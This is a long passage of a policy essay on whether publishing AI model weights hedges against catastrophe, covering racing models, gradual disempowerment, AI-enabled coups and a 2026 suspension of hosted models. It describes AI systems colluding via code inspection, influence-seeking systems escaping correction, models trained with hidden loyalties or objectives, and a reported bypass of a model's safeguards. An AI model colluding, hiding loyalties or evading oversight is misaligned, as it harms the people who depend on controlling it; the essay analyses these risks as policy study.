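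Such a deal would require each AI to trust the other to keep it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code to verify how the other will respond to a request. The essay presents this as a way to help people cooperate, but two AIs could also use it against people. Publishing weights might make this easier, because an AI with a copy of another model could test how that model responds to thousands of offers before making a real one.

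The disagreement depends partly on whether AI systems will have lasting goals that a deal could serve. A program that finds flaws in a plan and then stops would gain little from a deal that gave it half the world's resources. An agent that runs a company for years, remembers its past dealings and wants the company to grow would have more to gain. Businesses have good commercial reasons to build the second kind, even though Drexler recommends the first.

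Drexler's proposal also needs someone to organize it. A hospital or government can choose several unrelated models, separate their tasks and control what they send each other. Open release gives such an organization more models to choose from, including some that the developer being checked cannot withdraw. But nobody controls communication among all the AI agents on the internet. Drexler therefore gives a good reason to use published models in a carefully designed system of oversight, but much less reason to expect a balance among whatever systems people run.

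### Losing power without a ruler

Even if AI systems prevented one another from taking over, people might still lose control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two ways this could happen in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force reduces reported crime instead of actual crime, and a company raises its recorded profits without making its owners better off. The measured results keep improving while people become less able to understand what is happening or change it.

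In his other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence because this helps them perform well. They behave well as long as people can correct them. Then a war or another shock makes several automated systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and people cannot recover control. No single AI has to plan this. Having a variety of systems helps only if some important ones keep working when the rest fail, so the evidence of shared errors matters here too.

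In the main story of Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies automate their management one after another and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Those that keep people in charge are slower and lose business to automated competitors. Eventually the automated companies form a self-sustaining production network that no longer serves people and uses up resources they need to live. Stopping any one company would not help, because another would take over its role.

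A small advantage would be enough to start this. Suppose two companies begin at the same size. One lets AI make nearly all its decisions and grows by 15 percent a year, while the other has managers review the AI's decisions and grows by 10 percent. After 20 years the first company accounts for 71 percent of their combined business, without coercing anyone. The second company's managers may have foreseen this, but reviewing their own company's decisions could not stop the other from growing.

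Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond business in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI can do these things, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if each AI does what its operator asks. The changes may also reinforce each other. A rich automated industry could influence laws and public opinion, making itself harder to limit through politics.

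This is a serious problem for the hedge because each step may be reasonable for the person taking it. A shop owner who hands pricing to an AI earns more, and a ministry that hands over benefit claims clears its backlog. Open weights let more people do this, at lower prices and without a provider that could impose limits. But releasing weights probably adds less to this problem than to misuse, since businesses can already rent closed models for the same jobs. It mainly removes a few points where a government or company could slow the process for everyone.

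### What people keep by owning a model

Defenders of open release can answer that people who own their AI are better able to resist. They would be closer to Alexander's yeomen than to his serfs, and their model could negotiate for them without favoring the company that made it. If millions of people have AIs that help them understand policies, find allies and make binding agreements, they may be able to solve some of the coordination problems that Christiano and Critch describe. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that concentrating power in one organization would encourage competition for the top position, which often favors ruthless people.

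A model that everyone can download gives nobody an advantage in a negotiation. People have bargaining power when they can withhold something others need, and today that is mostly their labor. If AI replaces that labor, a person running the model on one chip would be negotiating with companies running the same model on a million chips. Those companies could do without the person's business much more easily than the person could do without food or electricity.

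An owner who can leave an AI provider still cannot leave an economy in which automated companies own most of the land and energy. A community might keep human managers and trade mainly among its own members if it had enough land, energy and legal protection to survive being poorer than its neighbors. Downloaded weights would help it run its own services but would not provide land, energy or legal protection.

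Owning a model would be most useful while employers still need workers and governments still need voters. People could then use their AIs to organize for lasting claims on income, land and compute, which would be much harder to obtain after they lost their bargaining power.

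## Does open release make developers race harder?

Competition can push AI developers to skip safety work, just as it pushes the companies in Critch's story to automate their management. If publishing weights intensifies that competition, it raises the risk of a takeover by a misaligned system, which the hedge is meant to reduce. In the earlier example, raising the probability of a takeover attempt from 4 percent to about 5.3 percent was enough to cancel the benefit of publication.

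### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom examined this danger in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017), when he knew of no other academic work on the question. He defines openness as releasing all relevant source code and platforms as promptly as possible and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He treats it as a matter of degree, since even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for instance by letting outsiders listen to research meetings through always-on microphones.

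This definition covers the methods for building AI systems, and a set of weights is only one product of those methods. Bostrom's argument is therefore weaker for a company that releases only weights than for one that also describes its training methods in detail, as many publishers of open-weight models do.

Developers differ in algorithms, computing power and data. Sharing algorithms removes one of these differences, so Bostrom expects it to leave more developers near the front when somebody is about to build a superintelligence. A simple model in his notes shows how much sharing can narrow the gap between developers. Suppose an AI requires ten key ideas, and a large group has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, while a lone researcher has a 50 percent chance. If both must find all ten, the group is about 357 times as likely to succeed (0.9¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰). If others have published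 nine of the ideas, the group is only 1.8 times as likely to succeed.

The leader in a close race has little time for safety work. Suppose developers can finish the controls for an AI only after the AI works, and this takes another six months. A leader with a year's advantage can do the work and still be first, but if a leader with a month's advantage stops to do it, a less careful developer may take the lead. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one will proceed without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

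Safety may also reduce performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If the work a developer gets from each chip doubles every four months, a leader with as many chips as its rivals would need a lead of about 27 months to use the safe AI and still keep up. With a four-month lead, it could accept only a twofold slowdown.

Bostrom agrees with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI. But he thinks openness also makes a singleton less likely, and that the lack of one could be catastrophic. A singleton does not have to serve a small group, and it could solve problems that independent states cannot. For example, advances in biology might make it cheap to create a destructive microorganism and prohibitively expensive to protect against it. If many independent groups had the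 technology, one of them would probably release the organism eventually, by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt.

His other example is an economy of digital workers. Their owners would have reason to keep making copies until the last one earned only the cost of its hardware and electricity. If digital workers can suffer, a country that protected them by law might lose their work to countries that did not, whereas a singleton could set one rule for everyone.

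These examples show what a well-run singleton could prevent. A company or government that used a long lead to impose its rule might prevent the same things but do much worse ones itself. The downside of making a singleton less likely therefore depends on how one would form and who would run it.

Openness also lets outsiders help with safety. Bostrom suspects that developers deceive themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outsiders' opinions may therefore be especially valuable in safety research. This benefit applies to weights at least as much as to code, since researchers need a model's weights to examine how it works.

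Bostrom reached only tentative conclusions. He thought the risk of tightening the race was an important argument against openness about code and science near the arrival of advanced AI, but that sharing safety methods was clearly good. He found the case for a close race more plausible for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because a close race would make the benefits of AI more likely to reach many of them.

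### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already described the trade-off between safety and speed mathematically. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects the result much more than cutting corners does.

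Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team reduces its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to keep reducing safety until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and the chance of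 a disaster is 50 percent.

With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same reduction costs it only 0.002. The teams therefore continue down to a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. In general, teams without information choose

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For µ = 1 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

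| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the next team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This is the simplest form of Bostrom's later argument about pausing, because below that maximum, halving the lead halves the level of safety the leader can maintain.

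Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was always safest when teams knew nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or every team's depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. They also found that adding teams increases the danger when teams know nothing or everything. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

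The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything and that nobody punishes a team for cutting corners. Real developers can lose customers or face lawsuits if their AI systems misbehave. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of a close race, which the model would not predict for a company that cared only about finishing first.

Publishing weights could increase n by giving weaker developers a better model to start from, and reduce µ by bringing the teams' capabilities closer together. Both changes make the race more dangerous. But publication might also reduce enmity, e, because a team has less to fear from a rival's success if it expects to share in it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies for this purpose. If publication increased the number of teams without information from two to five, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the danger the same,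 even if µ did not change. However, publishing weights would probably add fewer teams than publishing source code, since most people who download a model cannot build its successor.

### Do free models make winning less valuable?

Companies may have less reason to race if none of them can own the result. Bostrom traces this idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Companies invest in new ideas partly because they hope to profit from them for a while without competition, and free copies reduce that profit. Bostrom adds that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, and should find it easier to cooperate.

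He also explains why companies might keep investing. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator has a short monopoly even without legal protection. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the software is free, as Nvidia's chips do. Fortune (2025) reports that Zuckerberg has said Meta's business does not rely on selling access to models. It also notes that open release can erode the advantage of companies that do rely on it.

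Free models could either weaken or intensify a race. As an invented example, suppose a leading model earns $1 billion a month until a free model matches it. It earns $12 billion if that takes 12 months and $4 billion if it takes four. If the model costs $5 billion to develop, a company facing the four-month lag will not develop it. If the model costs $3 billion, the company still will, but it will need a successor after four months instead of 12. A short lag may therefore drive some companies out of the race and make the others hurry.

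The leading companies have continued to act as if the rewards remain. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI at least tripled its computing power that year. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, although Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 in January. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* reported new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's initial public offering.

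This is good evidence that free models have not stopped the race, but weak evidence about whether they slowed it, since spending might have grown even faster without them. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Published a 6,500-Word Essay on AI* reports that investors were becoming impatient with Meta's AI spending after its free cash flow collapsed. Investors therefore do not support every expensive attempt to catch up, but the report does not show that free models were the reason. Breakthrough Journal also mentions a suspicion that industry leaders want to slow down because they have spent so much on "a race that none can win", which would mean some of them already doubt that winning will pay.

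Meta's changes of policy suggest that companies publish more readily when they are behind. CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026) reports that Meta switched from its open Llama models to a closed one in late 2025 to compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It returned to open release in August 2026, while still behind them. Bostrom warned that a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it. Meta could not recall the Llama models people had downloaded, but it could keep its next model secret. Rivals therefore cannot count on access to the most valuable systems, and publication probably reduces enmity less than Bostrom's argument about cooperation suggests.

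### The calls to pace the frontier

In 2026, several industry leaders called for slower development. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress among companies, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk also endorsed the essay.

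Evaluators can find problems without slowing anyone down. By November, OpenAI had what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators", but it and Anthropic were still launching new models. A company can accept inspection on its own with little risk to its position, but it may lose the lead if it slows down and its competitors don't.

Zuckerberg did not join these calls. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the magazine The Argument, contrasts him with Altman and Amodei. Yank-Jacobs writes that, whatever their business interests, those two have worried publicly about runaway AI since the 2010s. He accuses Zuckerberg of spending that decade increasing political extremism and addicting teenagers to his platforms, with little apparent thought for the consequences. He also objects that Zuckerberg changed his high-minded justifications to suit the political mood.

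This is a reason to distrust Zuckerberg's promises, but it does not show that open weights make the race more dangerous. Altman and Amodei's long record of concern has not kept their companies out of the race either. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) supports his case for openness but calls him the last person to trust to deliver it. Platformer observes that Zuckerberg also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which give Meta's open-weight models an advantage over Chinese ones.

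Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more like Amodei. In November he warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

### A four-month lead and a six-month pause

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of the best published model and pauses for six months to finish the safety work in Bostrom's example. If the publishers continue at their usual speed, they catch up after four months. How far they get in the last two months depends on how well they can progress without a better model to learn from.

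| Publishers' speed after they catch up | Their position when the leader resumes |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 months ahead |
| Half their usual speed | 1 month ahead |
| Zero, because they depended on distilling the leader | Level |

In the last case, the leader loses its advantage but nobody overtakes it. Distillation therefore makes a long pause less risky for the leader than the four-month lag suggests, provided the publishers depend on distilling the leader's models. But if they can learn enough from other closed developers that have not paused, they will keep improving their own models.

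This complicates the dispute over distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, while Zuckerberg defends a right to "learn from anything you can observe". A successful crackdown would probably increase the leader's advantage and so let it pause for longer. But the publishers that remained competitive would be those that could make progress on their own, so they would not stall when the leader stopped.

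The leader may also be further ahead than the public lag. If that lag is four months and the leader finished its best model three months before selling it, its real lead is seven months, and it would still be a month ahead after a six-month pause. Its executives would know this, but its competitors and the public might not.

Closed competitors are currently a bigger obstacle to a pause than developers that publish their weights. Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index in November. If Anthropic alone had paused then, OpenAI could have taken the lead almost immediately, even if nobody had published weights. Progress by open-weight developers would become the main obstacle only if the leading closed developers agreed to pause together.

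### Can an agreed slowdown bind publishers?

An agreement to pause could not control everyone who has downloaded a model, but it would only have to bind the developers that train new models near the frontier, and their large data centers are hard to hide. But many of the companies that publish such models are Chinese, so an agreement among American laboratories would leave them free to continue. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, a critic of Zuckerberg's August essay, wants governments to facilitate a pause. Governments could at least enforce it within their own borders.

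Developers that are behind have the most to gain by staying out of an agreement to pause, because they can catch up while the leaders wait. If one of them trains a stronger model and publishes the weights, everyone gets the capability the pause was meant to delay, and nobody can withdraw it. If it keeps the model secret, fewer people can misuse it, but the holdout alone has the advantage. Publication could therefore make the other companies less anxious about falling behind, because they could use the model too, but it would defeat the safety purpose of their pause.

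Each party would also need to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. The finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous applies to teams that each choose their own level of safety, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires. Evaluators inside a laboratory might be able to confirm that it had stopped a training run without telling its competitors how capable its existing models were.

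An agreement could also stop the leaders from advancing while letting publishers catch up, which would take four months in the example. People who want published models to check the leading system therefore have a reason to support such a pause, since it would close the gap without creating a more capable system. But the newly published models would also spread any dangerous skills the leading models already had, so the parties might have to limit what publishers could release as well as what the leaders could train.

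## What protects against a developer that keeps its best system to itself?

The people who run a leading developer, or a government that controls it, could try to seize power with an AI that does exactly what they tell it. Better alignment would not necessarily prevent this, because they would need a reliably obedient system. Publishing weights can give their opponents a model to use, but it does not change whom the best system obeys.

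### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought. They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone builds hidden loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve a whole institution.
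- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is very good at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

Open weights help most against exclusive access, but only once a published model matches the system the developer kept to itself. If the developer's real lead is seven months, as in the earlier example of a pause, a published model might arrive in time to help against a plot that takes a year, but not against one that takes six months.

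A coup requires a smaller lead than a decisive strategic advantage does. The plotters have to defeat only the people in one country who would stop them, and they may already control the police or part of the army. A lag too short to let anyone dominate the world could still be long enough for someone to take over a government. But opponents of a coup don't always need an equally capable model. A parliament could use an older one to protect its computers or to search public spending records for signs of a secret program.

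Publishing a model's weights makes access to AI less exclusive, but it also lets more people misuse AI without supervision, including plotters outside the leading developer. A company that hosts a closed model can train it to refuse to plan a coup and can look for plotters among its users, but a colonel who downloads an open model can remove the refusals and plan in private.

Open weights offer little protection against AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. If a president replaces drone pilots and tax inspectors with AI that obeys only the president, the opposition gains little from downloading the same model, because the president still controls the drones and the tax records. Publishing weights could even make such a workforce easier to build. A ruler whose country has no AI industry could fine-tune a published model to be loyal and run it on government computers, whereas the provider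 of a closed model could cut off the ruler's access.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, and technical measures to enforce those rules. An army might, for example, use systems that refuse plainly illegal orders and require two officials to approve the use of force. It matters much more whether the president can remove these restrictions alone than whether the underlying model's weights are public.

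Open weights have a clearer benefit against hidden loyalties, because outsiders can examine the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. But most developers that publish weights keep the training data private, so outsiders would usually have a harder task than the successful teams.

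Outsiders can inspect only the model the developer publishes. If that model is clean, they still learn little about a stronger one the company uses internally or a version it has modified for the army. An AI with a secret loyalty might also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them.

A government could reduce this problem by using only published models for sensitive work. It could compute a digital fingerprint of the file on its machines and check that it matches the fingerprint of the file outsiders have examined. But its model would usually be months behind the leading developer's, and foreign attackers could study the same file for weaknesses. The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so an official could still give an unaltered model new standing instructions to serve one person.

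### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The best practical reason to hold a model's weights is that a provider or a government can withdraw access to a hosted model. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models three days after their release.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 releases of June 9 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

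On June 12, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

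The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Moonshot publishes the weights of its leading models.

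Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and other accounts differ. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that nearly all public information is secondhand, much of it from parties with a stake in the outcome. One single-source report suggested officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

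The government restored access in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that these were around 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

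As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement "a fragile truce".

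OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. Sobhan quotes Altman as saying that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

The government's motive is hard to judge. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that customers outside the United States lost the models whether the motive was security or politics. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats the suspension as the moment this threat became real, and calls for more European digital autonomy.

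The suspension is good evidence that a government can remove a hosted model worldwide within hours, without publishing its reasons. It is weaker evidence that downloaded weights would have replaced the model, because nobody could download an equal of Fable 5. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but those were also closed. According to Raschka, the strongest American open-weight model did not reach Fable 5's level until December. A business with a downloaded model would still have been able to use it. Downloaded weights therefore protect against losing all access to AI, as when a locally run model helped Hugging Face after hosted ones refused, but they do not remove the leader's advantage.

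The order would also have been a poor defense against a coup. As Anthropic describes it, it did not bar American citizens inside the company or the government from using the models. Such an order can exclude the public and foreigners while the people best placed to seize power keep their access. To stop a developer's executives, officials would have to forbid the company from running the model at all, or have the owners of its data centers cut off the power.

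### Narrower ways to share a capable model

Other measures can spread capabilities beyond the leader. A developer can publish a model's weights after a delay, give selected defenders access through its own service, or, as Zuckerberg proposes, give governments early versions, called checkpoints, before training is complete. Several closed developers can check one another, and outside evaluators can work inside each of them.

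In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defenses against rogue AI. With several laboratories, the failure or capture of one would not disable the whole defense.

The table compares these measures with immediate publication on whether they shorten the lag, reach people independent of the leader, let someone revoke access to a dangerous model, and let the leader or a government cut off its opponents.

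| Measure | Shortens the lag? | Reaches independent parties? | Revocable if dangerous? | Can the leader or a government cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Yes, for that model | Yes, anyone with the hardware | No | Not existing copies, but either can stop the next release |
| Delayed publication | Partly | Yes, after the delay | Only before release | Only before release |
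| Access for vetted defenders | Yes, for those selected | Only those the provider or government accepts | Yes | Yes, both can |
| Early checkpoints for governments | Yes, for governments | Independent of the company only | Not if the government holds the weights | The company can refuse future copies, unless the law requires them |
| Several closed developers | Only if they are nearly level | Independent of one another, but often under one government | Yes, each can withdraw its own | A government can, but one developer can't |
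| Bengio's network | Only with enough compute and good models | Yes, if its oversight works | Yes, while the weights stay inside | Difficult if the laboratories are in several countries |
| Evaluators inside developers | No | They can inform outsiders, but don't give them a model | No weights to recall | Yes, but others may notice |

A delayed-publication rule keeps the lag within a known limit as long as developers obey it. If every developer published each model six months after selling it, nobody would have to wait for a competitor to catch up. But executives planning a coup could break the rule, or avoid it by never selling their best model. Their opponents would then have every earlier model but not that one. Counting the delay from the end of training would prevent this evasion, provided that outsiders could find out when training had ended.

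Access for vetted defenders can reduce the lag to zero, so it is very useful against criminals and foreign attackers. But the June suspension shows that the government can decide who counts as a defender. American operators of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones, on June 30. A newspaper that investigates the government, or a party that opposes it, might never be approved.

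Early access can let the government examine a new model before anyone else outside the company. Sobhan describes a voluntary system, created by a June 2026 executive order, under which US officials can receive a model as much as 30 days before the developer's trusted partners do. Anthropic has promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with technical staff and substantial compute for testing. These arrangements can help officials notice that a company has built something dangerous. They can also let officials rely less on the company's honesty, which is useful if the threat comes from its executives.

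The same head start is dangerous if the threat comes from the government. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has sole access. A legislature's technical staff, the courts and allied governments could receive a checkpoint on the same day as the president's office. They would need their own hardware to run it, because they could not act as an independent check if they depended on the president for computing time.

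Several closed developers already provide much of the check that people hope to get from open weights. In November 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models scored the same on Epoch's index, so neither company's executives could count on a large lead. These companies also have far more compute than most people who download models. If one of them attempted a coup, the others could help the government resist it. But both companies are American, and in June the government restricted new models from both within two weeks. One government would have a harder time silencing developers in other countries, though a foreign company might not want to rescue another country's democracy.

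Bengio's network would need a lot of compute to be an effective check. Matching a company with 10 percent of the world's AI compute would take about 2 million H100 chips. Renting them at $1.50 per chip-hour would cost about $26 billion a year, or roughly $5 billion each if five countries shared the cost. Rich countries could afford this, but the network would also have to hire researchers whom the leading companies pay very well.

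The network would still need models close to the frontier. It could train its own, or governments could require the leading developers to deposit their weights with it. Deposits would shorten the network's lag behind those developers more reliably, but would make it an attractive target for thieves and anyone planning a coup. Bengio also designed the network to defend against rogue AI. Before relying on it against a government, people would have to know who could dismiss its directors or stop its funding.

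Evaluators inside a developer can examine models that the company has not released, though they do not give anyone a capable model. None of the other measures reliably allows this for a model that its developer wants to hide. An evaluator might notice that executives had ordered an unrecorded training run or that an internal model obeyed one person's instructions over company policy. Such evaluators are the best available protection against hidden loyalties in unreleased models, provided the company shows them everything.

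A company can also dismiss its evaluators, because the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September are only voluntary promises. But a sudden dismissal would warn outsiders that something might be wrong. The warning would be more useful if the evaluators could report to several bodies without the company's permission, and if those bodies could act on it.

### An off switch that several people control

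The last two tests in the table conflict, because anyone who can recall a dangerous model can also take a useful one away from opponents. Publishing the weights prevents this only because it makes any recall impossible, including the recall of a dangerous model. The choice therefore depends on whether someone is more afraid of a model that nobody can recall or of the people who would decide what to recall.

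Dividing control among several organizations can make this choice less stark. Suppose five organizations in different countries control the computers that run a shared model, and a shutdown requires a certain number of votes. Suppose also that someone planning a coup has a 20 percent chance of capturing each organization, and that each organization has a 90 percent chance of voting to stop a model that really is dangerous. If these chances are independent, the results are:

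| Votes needed | Chance that the plotter can shut the model down | Chance that the organizations stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring three votes to shut down a model works well against both capture and deadlock. If one vote were enough, a plotter would need to capture only one organization, and if five were required, one mistaken or stubborn organization could keep a dangerous model running. Publishing the weights makes shutdown much harder still, since everyone with a copy would have to agree to stop using the model.

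These figures depend on the organizations being independent. If all five rented their computers from one American cloud company, a single order could stop the model regardless of how they voted. The scheme also requires that no organization can secretly copy the weights and leave. Engineers could split the key that unlocks the weights so that several organizations are needed to start the model, but a thief might still copy the weights while the model is running.

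Ordinary law can divide control in a similar way. Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to how the government made the decision. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. If officials needed a judge's approval to extend a suspension beyond a few days, they could still act quickly in an emergency, but no official acting alone could keep a model from the public for long. This helps only while the courts are independent and officials obey them, so it protects better against the early stages of an abuse of power than against a coup that has already succeeded.

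### Stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should keep AI with catastrophic capabilities out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors. Wang ran Scale AI at the time and is now at Meta. Their position does not rule out publishing weaker models, so Wang could still have held it when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark.

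Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States can deter one another by threatening to retaliate, but a terrorist group may have no territory to threaten and may not care about its own survival. Rival states therefore share an interest in keeping weapons materials from these groups, and have cooperated to do so despite distrusting each other. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and make developers build safeguards against misuse. Publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would defeat both the protection against theft and the safeguards.

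This argument is strong in biology, where defense is slow and one successful attack could kill millions of people. It holds even if most people are harmless and the government is often unwise, as long as the government is less likely to start a pandemic than the most destructive of the people who could download the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one state a lead it could use to dominate the rest, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If it worked, states could check one another without publishing any weights.

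The threat of foreign sabotage would protect people much less from their own government than from another country's. China might sabotage an American project to dominate the world, but it would have less reason to take the same risk to stop an American president from ignoring an election. Foreign spies would also have to notice the project in time, and an attack on a data center could start the kind of war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

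The main objection to nonproliferation is that it gives power to those who enforce it. Governments would decide who may run the best models, and the few licensed developers would face less competition. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that such policies concentrate the market for AI models and create single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it in many of them. They add that a society relying on nonproliferation would be poorly prepared if the weights leaked anyway. They would rather make society resilient to misuse.

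How much power the enforcers gain depends on which capabilities they control. Hoefer describes two standards a government might use. An incremental-risk standard restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. A capability-based standard restricts any model with a sensitive skill, even if similar models are widely available. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

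The two standards could give opposite results in the June case. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon researchers' method gave an adversary nothing that Kimi K2.7 did not, so an incremental-risk standard would have left Fable 5 available. A capability-based standard could have justified restricting both models, along with most others that are good at programming. Hoefer warns that governments may drift toward the capability-based standard because it is easier to apply. An official can test whether a model finds software flaws, but judging what it adds to the tools already available takes much more knowledge. He wants the government to publish a standard specifying which test results lead to which restrictions.

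A published standard would also make abuse easier to recognize. If the rule covered only models that could help someone design a pandemic virus, a government that used it against a newspaper's document-analysis software would plainly be breaking it. Developers could still publish models for programming, research and defense, particularly if methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge work on large models. A rule covering every model that could find a software flaw would require official approval for almost any capable model, and people resisting an unlawful government would need that government's permission to use one.
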